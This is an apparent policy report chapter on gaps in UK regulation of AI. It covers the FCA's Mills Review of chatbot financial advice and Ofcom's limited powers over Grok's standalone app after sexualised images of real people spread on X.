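Campbell explains in *Using AI to make or influence workplace decisions* that the Equality Act 2010 protects job applicants as well as employees. Data protection law covers their CVs. But no body routinely inspects hiring as the FCA supervises lending. A bank might use the same model to assess mortgage and job applications, but its regulator would pay close attention only to the mortgage side.

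Enforcement then depends on the person harmed, who may not know that a model was involved. Data protection law entitles people to general information about how an organisation uses their data but, as Smakman points out, not to an account of how an assistant behaved in their particular case, which is the evidence they would need.

A case that the EHRC described to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 illustrates the difficulty, although it involved facial recognition and not a general-purpose model. An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because the app did not recognise his face. The software was worse at recognising black faces. The driver had little idea how to complain other than by going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, contrasted healthcare, which she considered well regulated, with social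 security, where the tax authority had tried to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimant had not left for good. Some had come home over the Irish land border, which the travel data did not show.

Regulators tend to see fewer gaps. At the same hearing, the committee's chair asked Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, whether anything fell outside the remits of all three bodies present. Breeze said he could not immediately think of anything, because the ICO and the EHRC work across the whole economy, though he mentioned "edge cases" such as AI chatbots and image generators. He later gave the example of false content that is legal and not harmful to children. It falls outside Ofcom's powers because Parliament deliberately left it out of online safety law, and he knew of no other UK body that regulated it. William Malcolm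 of the ICO accepted that there were "open questions" about foundation models.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom. All four similarly believe that existing law already applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to *DRCF*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, however, told MPs and peers in October 2025 that AI is regulated in the UK "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reported.

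The regulators say that some law applies nearly everywhere, and Birtwistle says that this does not amount to proper oversight. Both can be true. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 UK regulators with remits that touch on AI, but an employer's hiring software might still never be inspected. In 2023, the predecessor of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers for an analysis of the gaps, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the current committee, raised that request again with Narayan in February 2026.

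A fair objection is that regulatory coverage was scattered long before AI. Employers discriminated when they read CVs on paper, and no recruitment regulator stopped them then either. New products have also fallen outside old definitions. UK Finance cited "buy now, pay later" credit, which closely resembled regulated lending but was outside the FCA's remit, so the remit needed extending. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) also points out that AI is not the first highly complex technology policymakers have had to govern.

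The objection is right that AI did not cause these gaps. It suggests strengthening regulation in the weak fields one by one, which would also protect people from bad decisions that involve no AI. But a shared model makes an old gap more serious. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager could try another firm, but if both firms screen applicants with the same model, both may reject her because of the same bias. And even a good new recruitment regulator would have no authority over the model's use in schools or benefits offices.

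### Too few complaints in any one place

A model's fault can stay hidden even when every field has a regulator. In a hypothetical example, a model that confuses similar names is used in six fields, each with its own regulator. Each regulator opens an inquiry after ten complaints about the same problem. The fault leads to four complaints in each field, so no regulator opens an inquiry, even though there are 24 complaints in total.

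As many as 54 complaints could arrive without an investigation, if each regulator received nine. A single body that received all the complaints would have opened an inquiry at the tenth.

Real regulators do not use a fixed threshold, and a single death might be enough to start an inquiry, so the example applies best to harms that are individually small. Having every regulator investigate at the fourth complaint would not solve the problem, because most small clusters of complaints have nothing to do with a shared model and regulators would waste a great deal of time on them.

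Complaints probably understate the problem too. Smakman notes that people who come to trust their assistants may stop checking what they are told, so some will never notice an error. UK Finance made the related point that minor mishaps are less likely to come to light in fields without a regulator. Someone counting incidents might wrongly conclude that AI works worst in finance, because finance is better at recording what goes wrong.

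Aviation and medicine deal with this through incident reporting, in which an authority collects reports of failures and looks for common causes. In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane found that the UK had no effective system of this kind for AI. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI since 2014, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had no central, up-to-date picture of them. Some regulators collected reports within their own fields, but Shaffer Shane thought these were unlikely to capture the new kinds of harm that frontier models might cause. He proposed a pilot database that could eventually take in reports from all UK regulators.

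Pooling reports would solve the problem in the constructed example if each report named the underlying model, but that would be hard to ensure. The bank's customer, who complains about the bank's assistant, has probably never heard of the model's developer. The bank knows which company it buys from, but it may not know that the developer has changed the model. The six regulators may also describe the fault differently. One might call it a data breach, and another a mix-up of patient records. Without the model's name and some common vocabulary, the 24 complaints in the database would appear to be about six unrelated products.

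A pooled database is still among the cheaper improvements available, and regulators could start one without new powers over developers. It would help them notice the pattern, but they would then need someone with the authority to make the developer act on it.

### Many firms that fail together

The last problem can arise even if every firm's own record is acceptable. In a second constructed example, five firms each use a different model, and each model fails on 1 day in 100. The failures are independent, so one model failing makes another no more likely to fail. The probability that any particular three models fail on the same day is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. There are ten ways to choose three firms out of five, so three or more fail together on about 1 day in 100,000, or roughly once in 270 years.

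If all five firms instead use the same model, which also fails on 1 day in 100, all five fail together three or four times a year.

| | Five separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| A particular firm fails | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |
| At least one firm fails | About 1 day in 20 | 1 day in 100 |
| Three or more firms fail together | About 1 day in 100,000 | 1 day in 100 |

A regulator that examined the firms one at a time would see no difference between the two arrangements, because each firm fails equally often in both. The shared model even produces fewer bad days overall, but those days are much worse. If only one bank's assistant breaks down, customers can go elsewhere and the other banks can absorb the extra work, but neither is possible when all five break down together.

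Real cases fall between the two columns. Separate models may run in the same company's data centres or be trained on much the same text, so their failures are not fully independent. Firms that share a model may set it up differently, so a fault that ruins one product may not harm another. Sharing a model still clearly makes simultaneous failures more likely, and regulators know this. One lesson the DRCF drew from its work on AI agents was that heavy reliance on a few model providers "can introduce failures". In finance, the government had the power to bring critical suppliers under regulators' oversight but had not used it as of January 2026, according to MLex's *UK govt, regulators 'not doing enough' on AI risks in finance* (2026).

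Firms can reduce this risk themselves by paying for a backup model. If the second model also fails on 1 day in 100, independently of the first, both are down on only 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. That holds even if all five firms choose the same backup. A backup works well against outages, which are obvious. It helps much less when a model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, because a firm will not switch until it knows something is wrong.

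Firms may also buy less backup than the public would want, because each weighs the cost against its own losses and has little reason to count the extra damage done when its competitors fail on the same day. A firm's contract with the developer will not solve this, since it normally includes nothing about how many other firms depend on the same model. Somebody would have to ask all the firms to find out, and a sector regulator can ask only those in its own sector. If two of the five firms are banks, two are private hospitals and one is an energy supplier, no sector regulator supervises more than two of them.

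## What did the financial regulator do about chatbots that advise on money?

The FCA is one of Britain's best-equipped sector regulators. It writes its own rules, vets firms before they open, and can fine them or close them down. In July 2026 it published *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in consumer finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. In October it asked the makers of general-purpose chatbots to add disclaimers to the chatbots' answers about money. The FCA considers these chatbots outside its remit. If they are, it could not require even the disclaimers.

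### When talk about money becomes regulated advice

Financial regulation in the UK is activity-based. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is a crime to carry on a "regulated activity" in the UK by way of business without authorisation or an exemption. The Treasury decides which activities are regulated, and the FCA can only recommend changes. Regulated activities include advising people on investments and mortgages. The same rule applies whether the adviser is a bank, a technology firm or, in Mills's example, a dentist.

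Training a model is not on the list, but answering questions about money might be. Explaining how a fixed-rate mortgage works is information. Helping someone narrow down the options is usually guidance, which needs no authorisation. Recommending a particular lender's five-year deal to a borrower, based on their income and current loan, is regulated advice, at least when a mortgage broker does it. A chatbot can go from explaining mortgages to recommending one in a single conversation.

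The FCA says it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. This distinction is similar to the MHRA's intended-purpose test for medical devices.

Suppose the man at home asks a chatbot about his mortgage, and it tells him to switch to a named lender's deal but overlooks a £6,000 charge for leaving his current deal early. A broker who gave this advice would probably have broken a duty to check that it suited the customer. The man could complain to the broker and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the broker to compensate him. If the broker had gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme might pay instead.

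He has none of these protections if the advice came from the developer's own app. He could go to court, and Mills accepts that consumer law may sometimes help, but neither is as quick or as certain as the ombudsman. If his bank's assistant had given him the same answer using the same model, he could have complained about the bank, because a regulated firm is responsible for the AI it buys.

In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it. International Adviser reports that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the ombudsman or the compensation scheme if it misled them, although 73% knew that AI could be inaccurate.

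### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Mills to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His team drew on 140 written submissions, ran focus groups, talked to foreign regulators and commissioned a survey. The FCA says Yonder Consulting carried out the survey in April 2026 among more than 5,000 people with an everyday bank account, using quotas for age, region, ethnicity and other characteristics.

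About 26% of respondents trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Asked about someone who got investment advice from such a tool, only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route to redress, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). One in five said they would probably use AI that acted on its own within limits they had set. The FCA estimates that this represents 11 million adults, but people's answers about a product they have probably never used are a weak guide to what they will do.

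There is a strong case for letting people use these tools. Mills reports that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, so for most people the alternative to a chatbot's advice on pensions is no advice. Requiring every chatbot to refuse such questions would protect some people from bad answers but deprive many others of useful ones.

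Mills concluded that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound". He meant chiefly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers; the rules on keeping services running; and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their parts of a firm. Firms that responded wanted to know how to apply this system to AI and did not want it changed. Their views and Mills's are decent evidence that the rules work for regulated firms, although Mills helped build the Consumer Duty and firms have little reason to ask for stricter rules. They are much weaker evidence about companies the rules do not cover.

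The review's analysis supports this distinction. Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels by how much the human still does, and assesses how well each part of the framework works at each level. The table shows his findings on senior managers' accountability and the regulatory perimeter.

| Level and human role | Example | Senior managers' accountability | Regulatory perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | AI summarises a product's terms | Clear | Works well |
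| 2. Collaborator | AI and user compare savings accounts together | Clear | Tools outside it begin to influence choices |
| 3. Consultant | AI draws up a plan for switching and asks for preferences | Clear, but people may need to challenge the AI's output | Personal recommendations may resemble regulated advice |
| 4. Approver | AI prepares a transfer for the user to approve | Clear, but oversight is harder | Unregulated tools may do much the same job as regulated firms |
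| 5. Observer | AI carries out transactions within agreed limits | Meaningful human control is hard to prove | May miss the companies with the most influence |

Inside regulated firms, problems begin at level 4. Suppose a bank's AI agent moves a customer's savings between accounts every day, and she discovers months later that she has lost money. She agreed to the arrangement once, but not to any particular transfer. The executive responsible must show that he took "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach of the rules, which is difficult if the model is opaque and its developer has since changed it. Mills thinks the executive should remain accountable and that guidance could explain what counts as reasonable steps.

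Mills sees the regulatory perimeter coming under pressure sooner, at level 3, where AI makes personal recommendations and the human decides. An ordinary chatbot can already do that. The problem may also grow if developers start to charge for recommendations. If a developer earned a fee whenever a user took out a loan its chatbot had suggested, the chatbot would look a lot like a broker.

Mills's first recommendation was therefore a review of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter, within three to six months. It would examine how people use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm might result, and how the existing legal tests apply. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or leave things as they are. The law firm Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026)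 points out that Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter now.

### Many firms, few suppliers

Firms told Mills that they depended on a small group of American models and a few very large cloud companies. An outage at one supplier could therefore stop many firms at once, the kind of shared failure discussed in the previous section.

Mills also warns that, even without an outage, lenders that use similar models to judge credit may all withdraw from the same kind of customer, or all tighten lending during a downturn and make it worse. He adds that regulators may not be able to see how concentrated the supply of models has become, because they supervise mainly firm by firm.

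The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, had described similar risks in April 2025. It was concerned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risk in the same way. It chose to keep monitoring the problem and did not propose new rules for AI.

The UK already has a law aimed at such suppliers, the Critical Third Parties regime. The Treasury can designate a company if a failure in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) then oversee those services directly. They can set rules on testing and incident reporting, demand information and give the company directions. As a last resort, they can stop it from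 supplying financial firms. The regime covers any technology, so the Treasury could designate a model developer that met the test.

This would partly close the gap between deployers and developers. If the Californian developer's update made a model confuse people with similar names, the regulators could question the developer directly instead of having to rely on each bank to notice and complain. If the developer corrected the underlying model, hospitals and employers using it would benefit too.

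But designation depends on a company's importance to the financial system, and covers only the services it supplies to financial firms. It would not cover the advice that a developer's own app gives a user at home. A smaller developer whose model gave poor advice on debt would probably not qualify. Mills therefore wants the FCA to consider asking the government for wider powers under the regime, which he describes as "currently restricted to systemic issues".

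In January 2026, the Commons Treasury Committee accused the government, the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the regulators to run stress tests based on AI failures and urged the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers, as it had yet to designate any. The criticism about designation seems right, because the Treasury already had the power from Parliament and did not need an AI bill to use it.

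### Rules for an activity, without a licence

The Designated Activities Regime is better suited to chatbots that people use at home. It lets the Treasury designate a financial activity and the FCA make rules for anyone who carries it out, "even where the provider is not otherwise regulated", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. Short selling (betting that a share price will fall) is regulated this way, so an investor who does it must follow the rules but doesn't have to become an authorised firm.

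The Treasury might, for example, designate the activity of recommending financial products to consumers through a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA could then require developers to test their chatbots' answers, disclose any payments from lenders and tell users that the ombudsman cannot help them. It could do this without deciding whether a chatbot gives "advice" in the older legal sense, and without making developers meet every rule that applies to a bank.

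The FCA cannot itself designate an activity under the regime, which is one reason Mills suggests giving it more direct powers. Designation also would not automatically let users go to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, so the man with the £6,000 charge might still have nobody to pay him back.

Mills also suggests giving the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The FCA could then act against a developer that exaggerated the quality of its chatbot's pension advice. Like the CMA, though, it would have a much weaker case against a developer that was open about its chatbot's errors.

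### The FCA's response

The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. She said the regulator was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, EconoTimes reports. It would work with industry, other regulators and frontier AI companies on a framework for agents that act for customers, covering matters such as how an agent proves its identity and who is accountable for its actions. Rusu also wanted firms to include significant AI failures and near misses in their reports of major incidents.

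The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on the same day. The examples help firms understand their duties but add no new ones. This fits the FCA's standing policy: "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI."

Discussing general-purpose chatbots, Rusu acknowledged that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). She asked developers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", but the FCA set no deadline.

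A disclaimer could help if it explained that there is no ombudsman and no compensation, which young investors get wrong. Another warning about accuracy would probably change little, because most of them already know that AI makes mistakes. But no disclaimer improves the advice or compensates anyone who follows it, and a developer can ignore the FCA's request without penalty.

Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate changing the law on AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)). Her position is hard to reconcile with Mills's longer-term advice to seek new powers. It also makes the perimeter review look less likely to recommend that the government change the perimeter, which is one of the review's three possible outcomes.

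On 24 November the FCA issued *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA can enforce its rules against the firms it authorises, but its expectations of technology companies outside its regulatory perimeter have no more legal force than the five principles of the 2023 white paper.

Mills's timetable for the perimeter review runs until 6 January 2027. The FCA had published no conclusions from such a review by early December, and it is unclear from coverage of its October response whether the work has begun.

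### A missing power, or a law not enforced?

Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, thinks the FCA may be wrong that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice (*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, 2026). If he is right, some developers may already be carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation, and the FCA needs to enforce the existing Act before anyone asks Parliament for a new one.

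The wording of the law gives this argument some support. Whether a service is regulated depends on the activity, so a developer cannot avoid regulation simply by calling its product general-purpose, and the chatbot's mortgage recommendation looks very like a broker's. The test for investment advice is, if anything, stricter for businesses without authorisation. Since a change in 2018, most authorised firms give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, but an unauthorised business can break the law by advising on the merits of a particular investment, even if it does not tailor the advice to the customer.

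Fatchett acknowledges that there are also difficulties. A court would have to decide whether a company that sells answers on every subject is advising on mortgages "by way of business". The law exempts some advice in newspapers and information services whose main purpose is something other than giving advice, and a developer might argue that a chatbot is similar. An overseas company with no UK place of business can also sometimes advise British customers who approach it first. Settling these points would take a test case.

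Mills did not endorse Fatchett's reading, but he asked for legal experts to examine how the business test and the advice boundary apply to general-purpose tools. His request suggests the question is less settled than the FCA's public statements imply. The FCA should publish its legal reasoning, whatever the outcome of the perimeter review.

Winning the argument in court could still produce a bad result. Developers would have to seek authorisation or stop their chatbots from discussing particular products, and many would probably choose the second. That would most hurt people who cannot afford an adviser. Rules for a designated activity would address the same conduct in a more measured way, so there is still a case for using that regime even if Fatchett's argument is right.

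Regulated firms complained to Mills that they cannot offer the personal help that chatbots give freely. Under a new service called targeted support, they can make recommendations designed for groups of similar customers, but not for each individual. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed the review partly for the sake of a "level playing field" (International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*). The FCA could remove this disadvantage by loosening the rules for firms, and Mills suggests considering this later if AI becomes less prone to error. That might give customers better tools with proper redress, but it would not change the rules for general-purpose chatbots.

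### Finance against the five tests

1. Legal reach over whoever can fix the problem. The FCA has firm control over banks and brokers, and little over the developers behind them unless the Treasury designates them. On Fatchett's reading it has more reach than it admits.
2. Access to information. Authorised firms must answer the FCA's questions, but often they cannot see inside the models they buy. The FCA can also compel answers from anyone it suspects of unauthorised business, a power of little use while it maintains that general-purpose chatbots are outside the perimeter.
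3. Ability to act before harm. Authorisation lets the FCA check a new advice firm before it takes a single customer. A developer can add financial advice to a chatbot with millions of users overnight, and so far the FCA has only asked for a disclaimer.
4. Capacity to act. The FCA could commission a survey of 5,000 people and a review that identified the problem in detail, which many regulators could not. Mills still thinks it needs AI tools of its own to spot patterns across firms. Expertise is not the main reason it has done so little about chatbots.
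5. A named body responsible. For the bank's assistant, it is the FCA. For the same advice from the developer's app, the FCA says that the tool is outside its remit, and the CMA can deal with misleading sales practices but does not supervise financial advice.

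## What happened when AI chatbots tested online safety law?

Ofcom, the communications regulator, reached the limits of its powers in January 2026, when people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom could investigate X, the social network where the images were spreading, but it had little power over Grok's separate app. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had a similar problem with financial advice but would not advocate a change in the law. In Ofcom's case, ministers asked Parliament for a new power and got it within four months. They have not used it yet, so Ofcom still has little power over the app.

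### What the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on three kinds of internet service: user-to-user services, where people share content; search services; and services that publish pornography. Parliament passed it in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, but its categories come from an older internet of social networks and search engines. The main duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those protecting children in July 2025. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027.

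User-to-user services have the most duties. They must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, and assess it again before making any significant change. They must take proportionate steps to keep "priority" illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, away from users, and remove it swiftly when they learn of it. If children are likely to use a service, it must also protect them from some legal material, including pornography. Search services have similar duties for their results. Pornography services must use highly effective age checks.

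Suppose the Californian developer's model is behind three different chatbots. Ofcom's published guidance would place them as follows:

| Chatbot | Category in the Act | Main duties | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a social network, with replies that other users can see | User-to-user service | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, remove it swiftly, protect children, handle complaints | Private exchanges that the user cannot share |
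| Searches several websites before answering | Search service | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content in results, protect children | Anything the model produces without searching |
| Answers one user, from the model alone | None, unless it can produce pornography | Age checks, if it can produce pornographic images, video or audio | Everything else, including illegal content |

The Act mainly concerns material that people share with other people, so it made sense to leave out writing tools such as word processors. That reasoning is weaker for chatbots, because they write the content themselves.

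Many leading chatbots can search the web, so the Act covers them at least in part. But the coverage can change within a conversation. If a teenager asks how to lose weight fast, the chatbot might answer from live websites and then answer a follow-up from the model alone. On Ofcom's reading, the Act would cover only the answer based on the search.

The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether even the social network's chatbot produces regulated content, because the provider itself controls it. Ofcom considers AI-generated content to be user-generated once users share it with one another. That reading seems natural when a user posts an image, but it is less obvious when the company's own chatbot account posts it.

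### Ofcom's letter of November 2024

Ofcom had set out most of this more than a year before the Grok case, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots*, published on 8 November 2024. Two events prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Then users of a chatbot platform had created "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after seeing self-harm content online, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16.

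Ofcom explained in its letter that a site that lets users build chatbots and offer them to other users is a user-to-user service, so the Act covers what those chatbots produce. The Act also covers group chats that include a chatbot, and AI tools that search more than one website. Ofcom told companies to prepare and warned them of fines.

It did not mention what the Act leaves out, though a careful reader could have worked that out. The Act covers a chatbot character's answers if a user creates the character and puts it in a public library, but not if the company writes the same character and offers it to one user at a time, with no searching or sharing. The risk to a lonely teenager is much the same whether a user or the company wrote the character.

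Ministers acknowledged the limit a year later. On 12 November 2025, a minister told the Commons that only some chatbots were in scope and that the secretary of state had commissioned work on any gaps (Westminster Brief's *Online safety*). The same day, Narayan told Parliament in writing that AI "is already regulated". In December, weeks before the Grok images were in the news, Narayan asked MPs to point out gaps in the Act's treatment of chatbots (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*).

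### Grok on X, and Grok on its own

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until Friday to explain itself. X and xAI both answered in time. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X (Ofcom, 2026, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). The investigation's questions included whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, whether it had taken proper steps to keep illegal images from users and remove them quickly, and whether it had kept children away from pornography. Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

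The Act's limits became public on 3 February, when Ofcom (2026) wrote in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the standalone Grok service. The Act covered images that Grok made on X because they could spread to other users, but its illegal content duties did not cover an image that Grok made for one person in its own app, even if the image was illegal.

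Ofcom still had one possible way to act against xAI. A service that can generate pornographic images must check its users' ages, and Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI for failing to do so. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation around the world, therefore slightly overstates the February decision by recording it as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom had already fined a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make clothed people appear naked, for lacking robust age checks. But age checks only keep children from using such a tool and don't protect a woman whose photograph an adult uploads.

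The criminal law also changed during these weeks. It was already an offence to share an intimate image without consent or to possess a sexual image of a child, real or artificial. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, became unlawful only on 6 February.

Ofcom used its compulsory powers to demand information in the X case, and in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok with accounts that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom also found a separate fault that, in certain circumstances, let accounts that had not proved their age see pornography on X. X fixed it, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about children without making any findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open and now focused on illegal content. By then Ofcom had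 issued no provisional decision or fine, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

After nine months, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision, which is slow for a case it called a matter of "the highest priority". X changed Grok within days of the investigation opening, so the threat of enforcement probably did some good, but it may not have done enough. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026), drawing on Reuters, reports findings that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

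Ofcom also lacks a quick way to make a company stop. The Italian data protection authority got ChatGPT taken offline within days, but Ofcom must ask a court for an order to block a service or cut off its income. In a letter to a Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explained that an interim order requires roughly as much evidence as a full one, and suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom order interim action itself in urgent cases (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). The problem is not specific to AI, so bringing every chatbot under the Act would not fix it.

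### The ICO's case against the developer

The ICO could investigate xAI directly. It contacted X and xAI on 7 January and opened formal investigations into both on 3 February, the same day as Ofcom's statement. The ICO said it would examine the companies' legal grounds for using personal data, their technical design choices, and the safeguards they built into the model (ICO, 2026, *ICO announces investigation into Grok*). This covers Grok's development as well as its use in the app and on X.

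Data protection law therefore covered the developer where online safety law could not. But it helps only when an image uses someone's personal data, as a sexualised picture of a real woman does. A sexualised picture of a child who does not exist may use nobody's, even though it is illegal to possess. The ICO has announced no outcome or penalty in either investigation.

AI developers can also be challenged in court. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, has brought a High Court claim against xAI. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the claim as a test of whether a developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate. A win for Asato could affect other developers too.

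### A power to change the Act

On 16 February the government promised to move quickly to bring chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later it tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The ministers handling the bill conceded in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services".

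The bill became law on 29 April as the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 248, which came into force that day, adds a new section, 216A, to the Online Safety Act. The new section imposes no duties on anyone, but it lets the secretary of state "by regulations amend any provision of this Act" to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

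An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of it can. Regulations could require its provider to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce it, and report child sexual abuse material, as social networks and search engines already must. They could let Ofcom demand information and impose fines, and could cover services based abroad. Ministers could also exempt some kinds of service or regulate only those above a threshold.

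This is a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulation. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* drew attention to its breadth. Both Houses must approve the regulations but normally cannot amend them. The government defended the power in the Home Office, Ministry of Justice and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). It said that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties, and that a power would let it act after consultation "rather than waiting for another suitable bill".

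That is a reasonable defence, because chatbots differ from social networks and badly designed duties could be worse than a delay. But speed was the main argument for taking a power, and the government then took more than seven months to start the consultation. It opened on 8 December and closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Parliament had foreseen some delay, so section 249 requires ministers to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations by then.

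The same Act creates criminal offences, for companies as well as individuals, aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material (Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*). Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* also describes an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. These offences may deter the makers of the worst tools, but they rely on police and prosecutors to act after someone has broken the law. They do not give Ofcom a continuing role in checking how a chatbot manages its risks.

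### What the new power leaves out

The largest omission is content that is legal but harmful. Suppose a single-user chatbot tells a 13-year-old how to hide skipped meals from her parents. A social network must protect children from content that promotes eating disorders, whether or not it is illegal. The new power extends only the duties on illegal content, so it could not make the chatbot's provider do the same. Regulations could cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide, because that is a crime.

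Much of the worry about chatbots concerns conversations that are legal. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that about two thirds of adults used chatbots and that both children and adults were turning to them for companionship. A companion chatbot may make a child more and more dependent on it without ever producing illegal content. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed in April, gave ministers separate powers over children's use of online services, but attention has mostly been on a possible social media ban. The amendment also does not cover legal falsehoods told to adults.

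The power also applies to services, and only indirectly to models. Regulations may cover the "design" of an AI service, so a provider might have to filter its model's answers or even retrain it. But if a companion app runs on the Californian developer's model, the duties would most naturally fall on the app's provider, as data protection law fell on Snap. Someone who runs a downloaded open model on a home computer is not using an internet service. Section 216A does not let Ofcom inspect a model's training in general, or hold back a release because of dangers unrelated to online crime.

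### From first warning to closed gap

Ofcom's 2024 letter described real harms from chatbots and set out categories that would not cover some chatbots.

| Date | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | Ofcom's letter | – |
| 12 November 2025 | A minister tells MPs that only some chatbots are covered | 12 months |
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom opens its investigation into X | 14 months |
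| 3 February 2026 | Ofcom says it cannot investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok service | 15 months |
| 29 April 2026 | The power to amend the Act becomes law | Nearly 18 months |
| 8 December 2026 | Consultation on using the power opens | 25 months |
| 26 January 2027 | Consultation closes | Over 26 months |
| Later in 2027 | Regulations due before Parliament | Unknown |

Someone who thinks the system worked would measure its response from January 2026. Within a month, Ofcom found the limit of its powers and said so publicly. Parliament acted 12 weeks later, without passing a general AI law or creating a new regulator, and limited the change to the specific problem. Ofcom will enforce the new duties using methods it already knows. On this view, context-based regulation should adapt this way, and a general AI statute written in 2023 would also have had gaps.

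There is a case that it failed. For 14 months from November 2024, Ofcom and ministers had the information they needed to spot the gap, but it took a public scandal involving images of children to produce a bill amendment. The amendment also depended on the luck of a suitable bill already going through Parliament, and the gap still has not closed.

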